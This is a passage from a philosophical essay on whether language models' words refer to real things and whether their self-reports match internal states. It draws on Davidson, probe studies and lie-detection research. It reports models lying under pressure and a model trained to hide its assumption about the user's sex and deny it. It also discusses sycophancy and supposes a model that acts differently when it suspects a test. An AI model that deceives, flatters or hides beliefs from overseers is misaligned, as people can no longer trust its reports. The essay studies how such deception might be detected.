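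The camera image is still a nearer cause of the model's answer than the key is. But the woman is looking directly into the drawer, so the image isn't a cause of what she sees. The two causal chains meet at the key. If she and the model were both looking at a photograph from a website, they would be more like Ludwig's television viewers, because both chains would pass through the photograph.

An AI agent working on a computer can share objects with a person in a similar way. If the agent says that a spreadsheet contains last year's sales and a colleague thinks the figures are from this year, either can open the file and check the dates. The dates in the file don't depend on what either of them said. If the colleague then changes a figure, the agent can open the file again and find the new one.

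This also weakens Fazi's point about mistakes. An agent might open the file and withdraw its earlier statement before any person noticed a problem. Fazi could reply that the agent has only received more tokens. That is true, but those tokens depend on what is in the file.

Sharing an object is not enough, though. In *AI in society* (2022), Quandt applied Davidson's triangle to machines, including a robot vacuum cleaner. The vacuum cleaner and its owner both respond to dirt, and an engineer could make it report "dirt" when it picks some up. Quandt doubts that it would have the concept of dirt, because it doesn't distinguish soil from crumbs or fur. He treats triangulation as a matter of degree, which leaves room for machines between simple detectors and full partners in conversation.

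Quandt also considers the philosopher Tyler Burge's objection that perception can pick out an object without language. If Burge is right, a camera could do more to connect a model with keys than any amount of conversation. Quandt replies that perception alone provides no standard by which a response could be true or false. This disagreement matters less for a model that can both look at a key and argue about it than for a lioness or a vacuum cleaner.

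Sycophancy, which Shapira and colleagues measured, is a more practical difficulty. If the model agrees that the key is a bottle opener just because the woman says so, its answer depends on her and not on what is in the drawer. She would then have no second observer, even though the model could see the key clearly.

### From the label to the dose

If a model and a person can look at the same objects, disagree about them and change their minds because of what they find, the person has good reason to think that the model's simplest sentences are about those objects and not about text. Many of those sentences must also be true, because if the model called things keys at random, the person would find no pattern to match with her own responses.

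Even this would not give each word a single referent, and Verheggen notes that Davidson never gave up his view that reference is inscrutable.

Success with nearby objects is also weak evidence about a model's beliefs on more distant subjects. The nurse could hold a packet of tablets up to a camera, and she and the model could agree on the drug's name and count the tablets. They would then be talking about the same drug, but neither could tell by looking at the tablets whether a dose would slowly damage a child's kidneys. The model would have to rely on what people had written about the drug.

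## Do a model's internal states match what its reports say?

Even if the nurse and the model are talking about the same drug, the model could state one dose while its internal activity represents another. If she has only its words, she has to assume they express what it believes. But a model may say something because a user is pressing it to, or because it is playing a role. The process that produces its statements about itself may also be separate from the one that guides the rest of its behaviour.

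Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model to assume that its user was a woman and to deny assuming so. When a user asked it to translate a few sentences about a trip to the bakery into French, it chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When a user asked whether it believed the user was male or female, it answered that it had no information about this. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, it stated that it knew the user was female and should deny it. An interpreter who relied on the denial would get the belief wrong, and would learn more from the translation.

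Chalmers cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which suggests that models' written reasoning often misstates why they answered as they did.

### Honest but wrong, or right but dishonest

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured insincerity with 1,500 test cases, each about a claim they could check, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model first receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, perhaps in a press statement or a grant proposal. The researchers then ask it about the claim three times without any pressure, and for yes-or-no claims they add two indirect questions to check that its answers are consistent. If the answers without pressure are consistent, they treat them as the model's belief. They count the answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief, and they count the belief as inaccurate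 if it contradicts the facts.

A model can be honest but inaccurate. For example, it may believe that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete and say so whether or not anyone presses it. It can also have an accurate belief but report it dishonestly, as when it believes that Gödel proved this but credits Peano to please a customer who is writing Peano's biography.

Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs, with a rank correlation of 0.87 across 27 models. But those models were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Among ten prominent models, all since replaced by newer ones, rates of lying ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. So an interpreter can't assume that a particular report expresses what a model knows just because the model knows a lot.

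However, Ren and colleagues identify beliefs by what the model says. This works if the model lies because of pressure. The model that hides its assumption about the user would presumably give the same denial to a neutral question, so their method would record the denial as its belief and count the model as honest. One of the benchmark's six categories has no neutral questions. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that in these cases the prompt supplies the facts, so the scoring assumes the model believes what the prompt says.

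A model can also mislead people without stating anything false. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some open models do this reliably. Suppose a model has the information that a woman's key is in the drawer and tells her, "You usually keep it in the box." The sentence may be true, but she will look in the wrong place. Ren and colleagues chose to test only explicit falsehoods.

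### Asking a model about itself

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, doubted that asking a model whether it has just lied would help the interpreter. They thought a model asked about its beliefs would probably not look up an internal record of them, because it only has to produce a reasonable answer of the kind that training favoured.

Later results are more encouraging. In 2025, Anthropic asked models to classify their own statements as truthful or not. The models scored 0.82 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tests included lies that researchers had trained the models to tell. The best technique Anthropic tried raised the score only to 0.88. However, Cooney and colleagues found that self-reports were unreliable in Llama 3.3 70B, the model researchers have most often used to build test cases for lie detectors.

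A high score wouldn't prove that a model can examine its own states. If it has said that Rome is in Spain, it can recognise the mistake by considering where Rome is, just as it could if someone else had said it. A question about the model's own assumptions, such as whether it takes the user to be a woman, is a harder test because the model can't answer it from general knowledge.

### What makes an internal state a representation

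To check a model's report against evidence other than its further reports, researchers have to find the relevant state inside the model. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

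Researchers can test for information with a probe, which they train on labelled inputs and then try on new ones. The information that the activity h carries about a property Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activity. A probe's expected error, measured in the same units, can't be smaller than the remaining uncertainty. A probe with a small error therefore shows that the activity carries a lot of information. A probe with a large error shows much less, because a better probe might have succeeded.

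The model might carry information that it never uses. In Harding's example, a model continues the phrase "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Suppose researchers erase the information about whether the subject is singular and leave everything else alone. If the model was using that information, it should now give "is" and "are" similar probabilities. If it switches to "was", the researchers have probably damaged something else, such as its information about tense. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give roughly the same readings before and after the change.

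The last condition rules out states that merely correlate with a fact. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, on Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that something is true only if, given that state, it is certain to be true. Such a state could never be mistaken. Harding tests for a mistake by correcting it. If a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, it may be treating "waltzes" as a verb. Researchers can change the model's internal activity so that probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then accepts the sentence, it had misrepresented the word.

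### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Chalmers's Othello example comes from the best-known experiment of this kind. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip several discs, so working out which moves are legal requires keeping track of the board. The network received only lists of moves such as "F4", not the rules or a picture of the board.

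After training on 20 million random games, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. When Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four opening moves and retrained the network, its error rate was still 0.02% on sequences not in its training data, so it had not just memorised games.

They then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activity, were wrong more than 20% of the time. More flexible probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with 26% on an untrained network of the same design.

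This showed that the information was there. To find out whether the network used it, Li and colleagues chose a single square, such as one holding a white disc, and adjusted the activity until the probe classified the disc as black. Each adjustment followed the rule

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

where x is the activity, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α sets the size of the step. They had to repeat this at each later layer, because those layers brought back information about the real board. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Its activity now misrepresented the game, and its moves followed the misrepresentation.

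*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that linear probes work well on the same network after all if they classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This makes sense because the network predicts moves for both players and the rules are the same for each. Friedman and Duede take the episode as a warning that researchers may look for their own concepts in a model and miss the ones it has.

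Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board, and the features they learned were very similar. Yuan and Søgaard matched these features to the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, which relies less on labelled examples than an ordinary probe. They still needed the real board to measure that accuracy.

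### From squares to sentences

A belief that Greg lives in Italy combines several concepts, so finding each concept in a model's activity isn't enough to identify the belief. The same four concepts would be active whether a text said that Greg lives in Italy and Anna in France, or that Greg lives in France and Anna in Italy. Chalmers describes an early solution by Feng and colleagues (2024) that uses three probes. One identifies the people, another identifies the countries, and the third matches each person to a country. The matching is possible because when the model links two items, their activity has matching values in a part that the researchers call the binding subspace. Together, the probes produce a list of propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy), which an interpreter could compare with what the model says about Greg.

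Chalmers considers this suggestive but far from open-ended, because someone has to decide in advance to look for people and countries. The search would miss a thought about Greg's cooking, for example.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for judging whether it is useful to call an internal state a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

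| Standard | What the state has to do | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mark statements correctly as true or false where the model ought to know the answer | States so unrelated to truth that they couldn't explain the model's success |
| Coherence | Stay consistent across rewordings, negations and combinations of statements | States that respond to how a sentence is worded |
| Uniformity | Mark truth in the same way for every subject | A patchwork, such as one code for cities and another for numbers |
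| Use | Guide the model's output as a belief would | Information that the model carries but never uses |

An experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), which Chalmers describes, shows why a model's use of an internal state is not enough to make that state a belief. They edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given the text "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edited state guided some of the model's answers but wasn't coherent enough to be much like a belief about where the tower was.

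Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly for researchers' convenience. A model that encoded truth differently for different subjects might still track it well, but nobody would know where to look for its beliefs about a new subject.

### Why the early truth probes failed

Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that probes could detect from a model's activity whether a statement was true. They trained the probes on about 6,000 simple statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. The probes generally did well when tested on a subject left out of their training.

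Levinstein and Herrmann reproduced this with another model and then tested negated statements. Their probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on ordinary scientific statements, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than chance. Training on negated statements about companies raised the latter figure to between 53% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned a feature that correlated with truth in the original statements but not in their negations. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that looks for consistent answers and needs no labels, and it failed to generalise too.

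Friedman and Duede describe later work that may explain the failure. Bürger and colleagues found two directions in a model's activity that are related to truth. Activity along the first is higher for true statements in general. Activity along the second is higher for true statements without a negation, but lower for true statements with one. A probe trained only on statements without negations can rely on either direction, because both give the right answer. The two directions give opposite answers on negated statements, so a probe that gives more weight to the second will usually get those wrong.

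Probes that use the general direction should do better. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found such a direction in larger models, and they could make a model treat a true statement as false by changing its activity along that direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, still find flawed assumptions in existing methods. They propose a probe with more than two categories, so it doesn't have to label every statement "true" or "false".

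### Lie detectors in 2026

Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute ran the most thorough recent test. They compared four lie-detection methods: two probes, a method based on the probabilities of a model's answers to unrelated questions, and another AI model that read the first model's written reasoning. On lies the models were prompted to tell, the probes and the probability method had a typical balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of the proportion of lies caught and the proportion of honest statements cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. Across 31 models of very different sizes, all four methods tended to work better on more capable models.

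Lies that a model learned in training are more worrying than lies it was prompted to tell, and Cooney and colleagues wanted to know whether detectors would also catch them. To test this, they needed models that believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may produce the words as a reflex with no belief either way. It isn't lying in either case. Cooney and colleagues examined seven groups of models from earlier studies and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

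They therefore trained 13 models, including the one that hid its assumption about the user. They kept only training examples in which the written reasoning stated the hidden belief, then tested some of the models on new tasks where the belief would matter but nobody mentioned it, such as the translation into French. The models that made assumptions about the user's sex acted on them in 60% of these tasks when built on one base model and 78% when built on a newer one.

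On these trained lies, the same three methods' scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The AI model that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected for beliefs that showed up in the reasoning, so the comparison favours that model. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They also found a calibration error in an influential earlier result, which had reported catching at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Correcting the error lowered the figure to 73%.

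### The labels come from the interpreter

Anyone who trains a truth probe has to label statements as true or false. Li and colleagues could calculate the Othello board from the list of moves, but no such calculation shows whether a drug harms children's kidneys. For most subjects, researchers have to rely on their own beliefs. They also have to choose statements that the model probably gets right, or the labels won't match its beliefs.

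Herrmann and Levinstein say that their accuracy standard is close to Davidson's principle of charity. An interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language starts with simple questions, such as whether there are chairs in the room, before moving on to subjects like monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise start with settled facts that a capable model should know. This is a sensible way to begin, but a researcher who rejects every candidate that fails the accuracy standard can only find beliefs that are mostly true on the subjects she tested, so she can't present their truth as a discovery about the model.

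This could mislead the researcher about the model that gets kidney disease backwards. Suppose the model has one pattern of activity for statements it accepts and another for statements it rejects. She trains a probe on a thousand correctly labelled statements about patients' kidneys. Nearly all the true ones produce the pattern for rejection, so the probe learns to classify that pattern as "true" and scores almost 100%. She concludes that the model is nearly always right about kidneys, although it is nearly always wrong.

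Testing for uniformity would expose this mistake. If she trained the probe on cities and animals first, it would show that the model rejects most true statements about kidneys. But if the model had every subject backwards, training on more subjects would only make her more confident in the wrong interpretation. The probe can't show that the model avoids massive error, because she assumed the model was mostly right when she used true statements to find its beliefs.

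Interventions can help with this. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model advises someone who wants to stay dry in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then shift the state that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards what they take to be falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, they have evidence that it had accepted the statement and that they have identified the two patterns correctly, without having to assume that it was right about umbrellas.

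They did have to assume that the model was trying to keep the person dry. A model that wanted people to get wet and believed that umbrellas soaked them would also recommend the umbrella, and would also stop if researchers weakened that belief. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that true beliefs would help a deceptive model as well as an honest one, though the two would behave differently. So researchers who use interventions have less need to assume that the model is right, but they still have to assume something about its goals and that it pursues them sensibly. In Davidson's terms, they can rely less on correspondence, but they need coherence as much as before. The assumption about goals was safe for the Othello network, because it was trained only to predict the next move. It is less safe for a chatbot trained to be helpful, agreeable and cautious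 at once.

If a probe trained on cities also works for chemical elements, it has probably found something broader than facts about cities, but it may still not be detecting truth. Researchers can check its readings only on questions whose answers they know. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the true answers to such questions are often also easy to verify online, or are what most Westerners believe. A probe for any of these properties could therefore pass the same tests. These probes would give different readings on a question that most people get wrong, but the researcher may have the wrong answer there too, as with the reporter that imitates human judgement.

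A model could also have beliefs even if no state inside it meets the accuracy standard. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, which is closer to Lewis's version of charity. Under that requirement, a model that learned from falsehoods could have false but reasonable beliefs, like the person raised on a misleading encyclopedia. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why models succeed. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) objects to tying representation to success at all, because someone who lines up a map of Toronto the wrong way round will keep getting lost but is still using a map of Toronto.

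### Starting inside or starting with behaviour

Chalmers hopes that his computational version of radical interpretation will eventually produce a "thought log", a running record of a system's beliefs and goals. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. Researchers would work out what a state represents from what usually causes it and what it causes in turn. Chalmers thinks they need both, because knowing the causes helps a lot in interpreting a state that responds to edges in a picture, but much less in interpreting one that stands for democracy.

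He admits nobody has a complete theory of this kind, and that computation alone may not be enough. If a planet had a different liquid that looked and behaved like water, a computer there could be in the same internal state as one here but represent that liquid instead of water. Researchers would then need to know about the system's surroundings, or settle for a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

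Friedman and Duede think this research has to begin with behaviour. They borrow two examples from neuroscientists. The first is that nobody would discover that birds fly by studying a single ostrich feather. The second is about electric fish that sense objects through distortions in their own electric field. Scientists first studied these fish by applying signals to the whole body. After watching the fish catch prey, they realised that prey produces signals in only a small area. When they applied signals like that, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Friedman and Duede want researchers to study models the same way, by varying the prompt, the available tools, the training and the earlier conversation before deciding what to look for inside.

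The two positions are closer than they look, since Chalmers counts what a system would do under different conditions among the facts researchers can use, and Friedman and Duede agree that studying a model's internals is worthwhile. For now, Friedman and Duede seem to be right about where to start. The detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested seemed to work well on prompted lies, and their weakness appeared only when the researchers tried them on models whose hidden beliefs they had checked in other ways.

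But behaviour can't reveal a belief that a model hides in every situation anyone tries. The model that denied knowing the user's sex revealed that it knew when it wrote in French. A more careful model might use masculine forms whenever the conversation looked like a test, and then only its internal activity would show what it knew. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can build and check detectors only with models whose lies they can already detect in at least one setting. They would have to guess how well a detector worked on a model whose behaviour never revealed its lies.

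## Which tests could separate reference to the world from agreement with us?

Even a perfect lie detector would show only that a model's reports match its beliefs. If the model believed whatever people usually say, its reports, its beliefs and its interpreter could all agree and all be wrong. To find out whether a model's words and beliefs depend on how things are, an interpreter needs evidence about how the model is connected to the world. In his 1990 essay "Turing's Test", collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson considered what that evidence would be.

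### What typed answers leave out

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. An interrogator types questions to a woman and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to tell from the typed answers which is which.

Davidson thought the comparison with a person in Turing's test was a distraction. He notes that even a pebble that never answered would get a score, because some interrogators might take it for an especially truculent woman. A machine could also think even if it were easy to tell from a person. In Davidson's modified version, the interrogator questions a single machine and decides whether it is thinking. She has only its answers as evidence, so she must work out what it means by them.

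Suppose a machine's answers are in perfect English and show a wide knowledge of the world. Davidson accepts that this can't be an accident and that thought must be responsible for it, but the thought may be someone else's. A programmer who understands English could have connected the machine's words to one another so that it gives sensible answers about dogs, although nothing connects its word "dog" to dogs. The interrogator would be right to find meaning in the answers, but the machine would mean nothing by them. A language model gets the connections among its words from training on human writing, so the writers take the programmer's place in this argument.

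Davidson objects that Turing's test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", whereas critics often complain that it considers only outward behaviour. The interrogator sees the words exchanged but not the things they are about, such as dogs. Davidson would let her watch whether the machine's answers depend on things and events that she can also observe. The machine would then need a body or instruments of some kind, because it would have to detect many of the same things she does.

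In the next essay in the collection, Davidson adds that a computer can print the departure time of an Alitalia flight from Turin without knowing when the flight leaves, because it doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Current language models can answer questions about flights and Tuesdays, so they meet this demand for background knowledge far better than the computers of 1990 did. But more typed answers can't show whether they have the connection with flights that he also requires.

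A machine could satisfy an interrogator who watched it among dogs and still not mean what she means by "dog". Engineers could program a camera-equipped computer to print "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. Davidson denies that the computer would mean dog if it had never encountered one before. He compares it to a man who learned the word "dog" from animals that look exactly like dogs but aren't, which Davidson calls "cogs". When this man calls a real dog a dog, he is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. *Davidson on Turing* (2005) gives a similar case, in which John's thoughts are about Bob and not Bob's double partly because John's causal connection is to Bob.

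Davidson thinks an interrogator can usually assume that people learned their words in the ordinary way. She can't assume this about a machine, but she can watch it long enough to see some of its history. This advice is useful because an interrogator who doesn't know how a machine got its old words can ask it to name something new.

### A new name

Lederman and Mahowald told GPT-4, now several generations old, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them, and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. The model chose the name "Marion Starlight" and wrote that this person was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the 1794 reaction against the Terror. The name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre. If nobody had used the name for him before, it can't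 have inherited this reference from the training text.

They also describe a harder task, in which a model draws a picture out of typed characters, names the picture's parts, and uses those names to describe it. Neither the names nor the parts existed beforehand.

Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the new names could get their reference from people. Human feedback during training probably isn't the source, because they expect models trained without it to do the task well enough. The reference needn't come from the developers or from whoever wrote the instructions, since the developers might have built the model only to measure how probable sentences are, and the instructions might have come from a random process. A reader taking "Marion Starlight" to mean Robespierre isn't enough to make the name refer to him, because readers can also find information in things that aren't language.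 If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and came only on nights before rain, people could use it to predict the next day's weather, but the frog wouldn't be using an English word. Lederman and Mahowald think it is simpler to say that the model intended to name Robespierre, and they count this as some evidence that models have intentions.

The evidence is weak, because a much simpler program could pass the Robespierre test. It could replace "Robespierre" with a made-up name throughout an encyclopedia entry and print the result. A reader would guess correctly, but nobody would say the program intended anything.

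The reader's guess also depends on beliefs she shares with the model. Louis Antoine de Saint-Just sat on the same committee and went to the guillotine on the same day, so much of the description fits him too. If the model didn't choose a name before it began, there may be no fact about which man it meant. Asking it afterwards wouldn't help, because it could infer the answer from its own description, just as she did. She could instead have it record the real name beforehand in a file that she opens only after guessing.

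The picture task doesn't have this problem. If the model says that the part called "Zib" is left of the part called "Morn", she can check by looking at the picture. But the picture consists of text in the conversation, so success would show only that the model can refer to things on the screen.

### Checking a system against a declared standard

Quigley and Maynard (2026) propose a set of measurements in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* to separate questions that a single score would obscure. An auditor first declares what each of a system's symbols should mean and how to measure errors. She then checks whether single symbols and combinations have those meanings, how far the meanings shift when something disturbs the system, and whether the system combines familiar symbols correctly in new ways. She also records which parts of the system produce the meanings, whether the system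 learned those parts itself, and whether they contribute to its success.

Quigley and Maynard tried this on a small network that moves around a square ten units wide. "RED" stands for a landmark at the point (8, 8) and "WEST" for a step of one unit to the left, so the command "RED WEST" should take the network to (7, 8). They counted a move as successful if it ended within 0.5 units of the right point. They trained the network on the single words and on six of the eight possible pairs, but held back "RED WEST" and "BLUE EAST".

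| | Point | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Correct target for "RED WEST" | (7, 8) | 0 |
| Sum of the network's own answers for "RED" and "WEST" | (6.957, 7.893) | 0.115 |
| The network's answer for "RED WEST" | (7.518, 8.260) | 0.580 |

The network had nearly the right meaning for each word, and adding its two separate answers would have worked, but it missed when given both words together. An interpreter who tried only familiar commands would have concluded that the network could go west of anything.

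Quigley and Maynard also found that random changes of a fixed size to the network's internal activity moved its answer by an average of 0.095 units, while the worst possible change of that size would have moved it by 0.84. A tester who relies on random changes could therefore miss a serious weakness.

Quigley and Maynard next disabled the part of the network that takes in words after the first. The network went from succeeding on seven of the eight pairs to succeeding on none, so that part clearly contributes to its performance. This doesn't show that training kept the part because it led to success, and Quigley and Maynard leave that question open. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of what internal states are about depends on the answer.

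The accuracy measurements can't by themselves separate truth from agreement, because the auditor decides which answers count as right. Quigley and Maynard acknowledge that a system may match the declared standard only by conforming to the analyst's choices. The position of a landmark in a simulated square is on record, but an auditor could take a drug's safe dose from a mistaken table. A model that had learned the same mistake would then pass, and a model that had the right dose would fail.

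Quigley and Maynard propose a further experiment, which they have not run, that would depend less on the auditor's opinions. Researchers would first check that a system trained to match pictures with captions and a system trained by acting on its surroundings were equally accurate on pictures. They would then break the usual connection between the cues that captions mention and the things that matter for the task. For example, cups in photographs often stand on saucers, so a system might look for saucers when asked for a cup. If the researchers put the saucers elsewhere, a system that relied on them would fail. Quigley and Maynard predict that the system trained by acting would depend less on such cues.

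### Using a word as people use it

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, points out that people rely on public signs to tell what someone is referring to, because they can't look into each other's minds to find a link between a word and a thing. Someone who refers to Paris can use the name in many contexts, tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, put the same point in other words, accept corrections, answer relevant questions and keep to the topic. Rhee calls this kind of organised pattern a referential profile.

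Rhee relies on existing experiments in which researchers changed models' internal activity. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature inside Claude 3 Sonnet that was associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Rhee takes this as evidence that a model can treat three ordinary words as the name of one thing. Rhee claims only that models have a derivative kind of reference that comes from human use of language.

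The public signs are good evidence that a model uses a word as people do, but much weaker evidence that the word refers to anything. A model can discuss phlogiston in many contexts, distinguish it from oxygen, and accept a correction about what eighteenth-century chemists believed, even though phlogiston doesn't exist. A model that has learned how people talk about a real thing may also have learned their mistakes about it.

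Testing whether a model accepts corrections needs particular care, because a sycophantic model will accept false ones too. A tester should therefore include some false corrections. If the model gives up a mistaken claim about Paris when she corrects it, but also agrees when she says that Paris is in Germany, its answers depend on what she says rather than on facts about Paris.

### Finding the same basket

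Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, tested whether two partners could identify the same objects by typing to each other. One partner, the director, saw pictures of 12 baskets in a certain order and described them. The other, the matcher, had those pictures plus four others and tried to put the director's 12 in the same order. They played four rounds with the same baskets, in a new order each time. Baskets suit this test because most have no obvious name of their own.

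The researchers used 89 pairs made up of people and copies of GPT-5.2, a model that can process both images and text.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| Model | Model | 18 | 92.2% | −5.3 points |
| Model | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | Model | 22 | The lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not statistically significant) |

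The people who worked together needed fewer words each round because they agreed on short names. One pair came to call a basket the "scary rodent". The phrase is false of any basket, but both people used it to pick out the right one. A matcher who insisted on interpreting the phrase as true would have had trouble finding the basket.

Pairs of models reused at least 60% of their descriptive words from one round to the next. The matcher often repeated the director's whole description before placing a basket, and sometimes it then placed the wrong one. An interpreter who read only the conversation would have seen almost perfect agreement and missed these mistakes, because they were visible only in the baskets.

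In other cases, the director described a basket incorrectly but the matcher still chose the right one. Zeng and colleagues don't explain this, but it could happen if two copies of a model misdescribe a basket in the same way, because the wrong description then works as well as a correct one. When the researchers paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy in the last round ranged from 8% to 63%. That fits this explanation, although they ran each combination no more than twice. They also cite a study by Jones and colleagues (2026), in which pairs of people and pairs of models both improved at identifying abstract shapes, but mixed pairs did poorly. A model's success with a person is therefore better evidence of ordinary reference than its success with a copy of itself.

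The falling scores don't all show failures of reference. In later rounds the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so a matcher could have recognised every basket and still lost marks. Zeng and colleagues had also turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning to keep its replies quick. With reasoning on, pairs of models scored between 92% and 100% in the last round, again in no more than two runs per setting. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current models. The procedure is still useful, because a partner has to choose an object and can't pass just by sounding as if it understands.

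### Moving the key in secret

A model could find every basket and still tell the woman whatever she expects to hear about her key. She could test this by having someone move the key without telling her. The design below gives the model a camera that covers both the box and the drawer.

1. The woman puts her key in the box and leaves the room.
2. Her brother tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he moves the key to the drawer. If it lands tails, he picks up the key and puts it back in the box, so that he spends about the same time in the room. He writes the result in a sealed record.
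3. The woman always sends the model the same message: "I left my key in the box this morning. Where is it now?" She doesn't know how the coin landed, so she can't give the answer away. The model also receives a current image from the camera.
4. Researchers save the model's answer and its internal activity. They read the activity with a probe that they trained on other objects, such as spoons and coins.
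5. The model unlocks either the box or the drawer for a courier who has come to collect the key. The woman doesn't see which one it unlocks.

They repeat this many times, each time in a fresh conversation. The predictions differ on the days when the key has moved. When the key stays in the box, almost any model would say "in the box" and unlock the box, so those results are uninformative.

| What the model does | Its report | Its internal state | What it unlocks |
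|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the key | "In the drawer" | Differs from days when the key stayed in the box | The drawer |
| Repeats typical text | "In the box", because the message mentions the box | Shows no difference that affects its report or action | The box |
| Says what the woman expects | "In the box", because she seems to expect it | Differs, as it does in a model that tracks the key | The drawer, if it is trying to help the courier |

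If the researchers looked only at reports, they couldn't tell a model that repeats typical text from one that says what the woman expects. The model's internal state and action help to separate the two, but a model that ignored the camera and guessed what she believed would still look like one that repeats typical text.

The researchers can also measure how much the woman's opinion matters. On half of the days, chosen at random, she adds, "I suppose my brother has moved it to the drawer." They then calculate two differences:

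The effect of the key's location is the share of "drawer" answers when the key is in the drawer minus the share of "drawer" answers when it is in the box, with her message unchanged.

The effect of her opinion is the share of "drawer" answers when she suggests the drawer minus the share when she doesn't, with the key in the same place in both cases.

For a model that tracks the key perfectly, the effect of the key is 100 percentage points and the effect of her opinion is zero. For a model that only says what she expects, it is the other way round. A real model may do some of each. Suppose it answers "drawer" this often:

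| | She suggests nothing new | She suggests the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the box | 2% | 30% |
| Key in the drawer | 70% | 98% |

Moving the key changes the share of "drawer" answers by 68 points, whichever message she sends, and changing her suggestion changes it by 28 points, wherever the key is. The model's answers mostly match the key's location, but they also depend considerably on what she thinks.

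A model could pass all of this by responding to the camera image, wherever the key really was. To check, the researchers could put scales under the drawer, give the model their readings, and sometimes show it an old image. If the image shows the key in the box but the drawer has just gained the weight of a key, a model that tracks the key should at least doubt the image. A state that follows the key through images on some days and weights on others is more plausibly about the key than about either signal.

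Even so, a few switches could pass the main test. A switch under the key could display the right sentence on a screen and open the right lock, but nobody would say the switch had beliefs. The rearranged interpretations in the permutation argument would also fit all the results. The experiment shows only whether reports track one kind of fact that the model can detect.

### Answers that nobody has yet

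The woman could have looked in the box at any time. For other questions, nobody knows the answer when the model responds, but someone can find out later, for example how high a river will be on Friday, what a parcel weighs or what a blood test will show. The interpreter writes down her own answer and the model's before the measurement is made, then compares both with the result.

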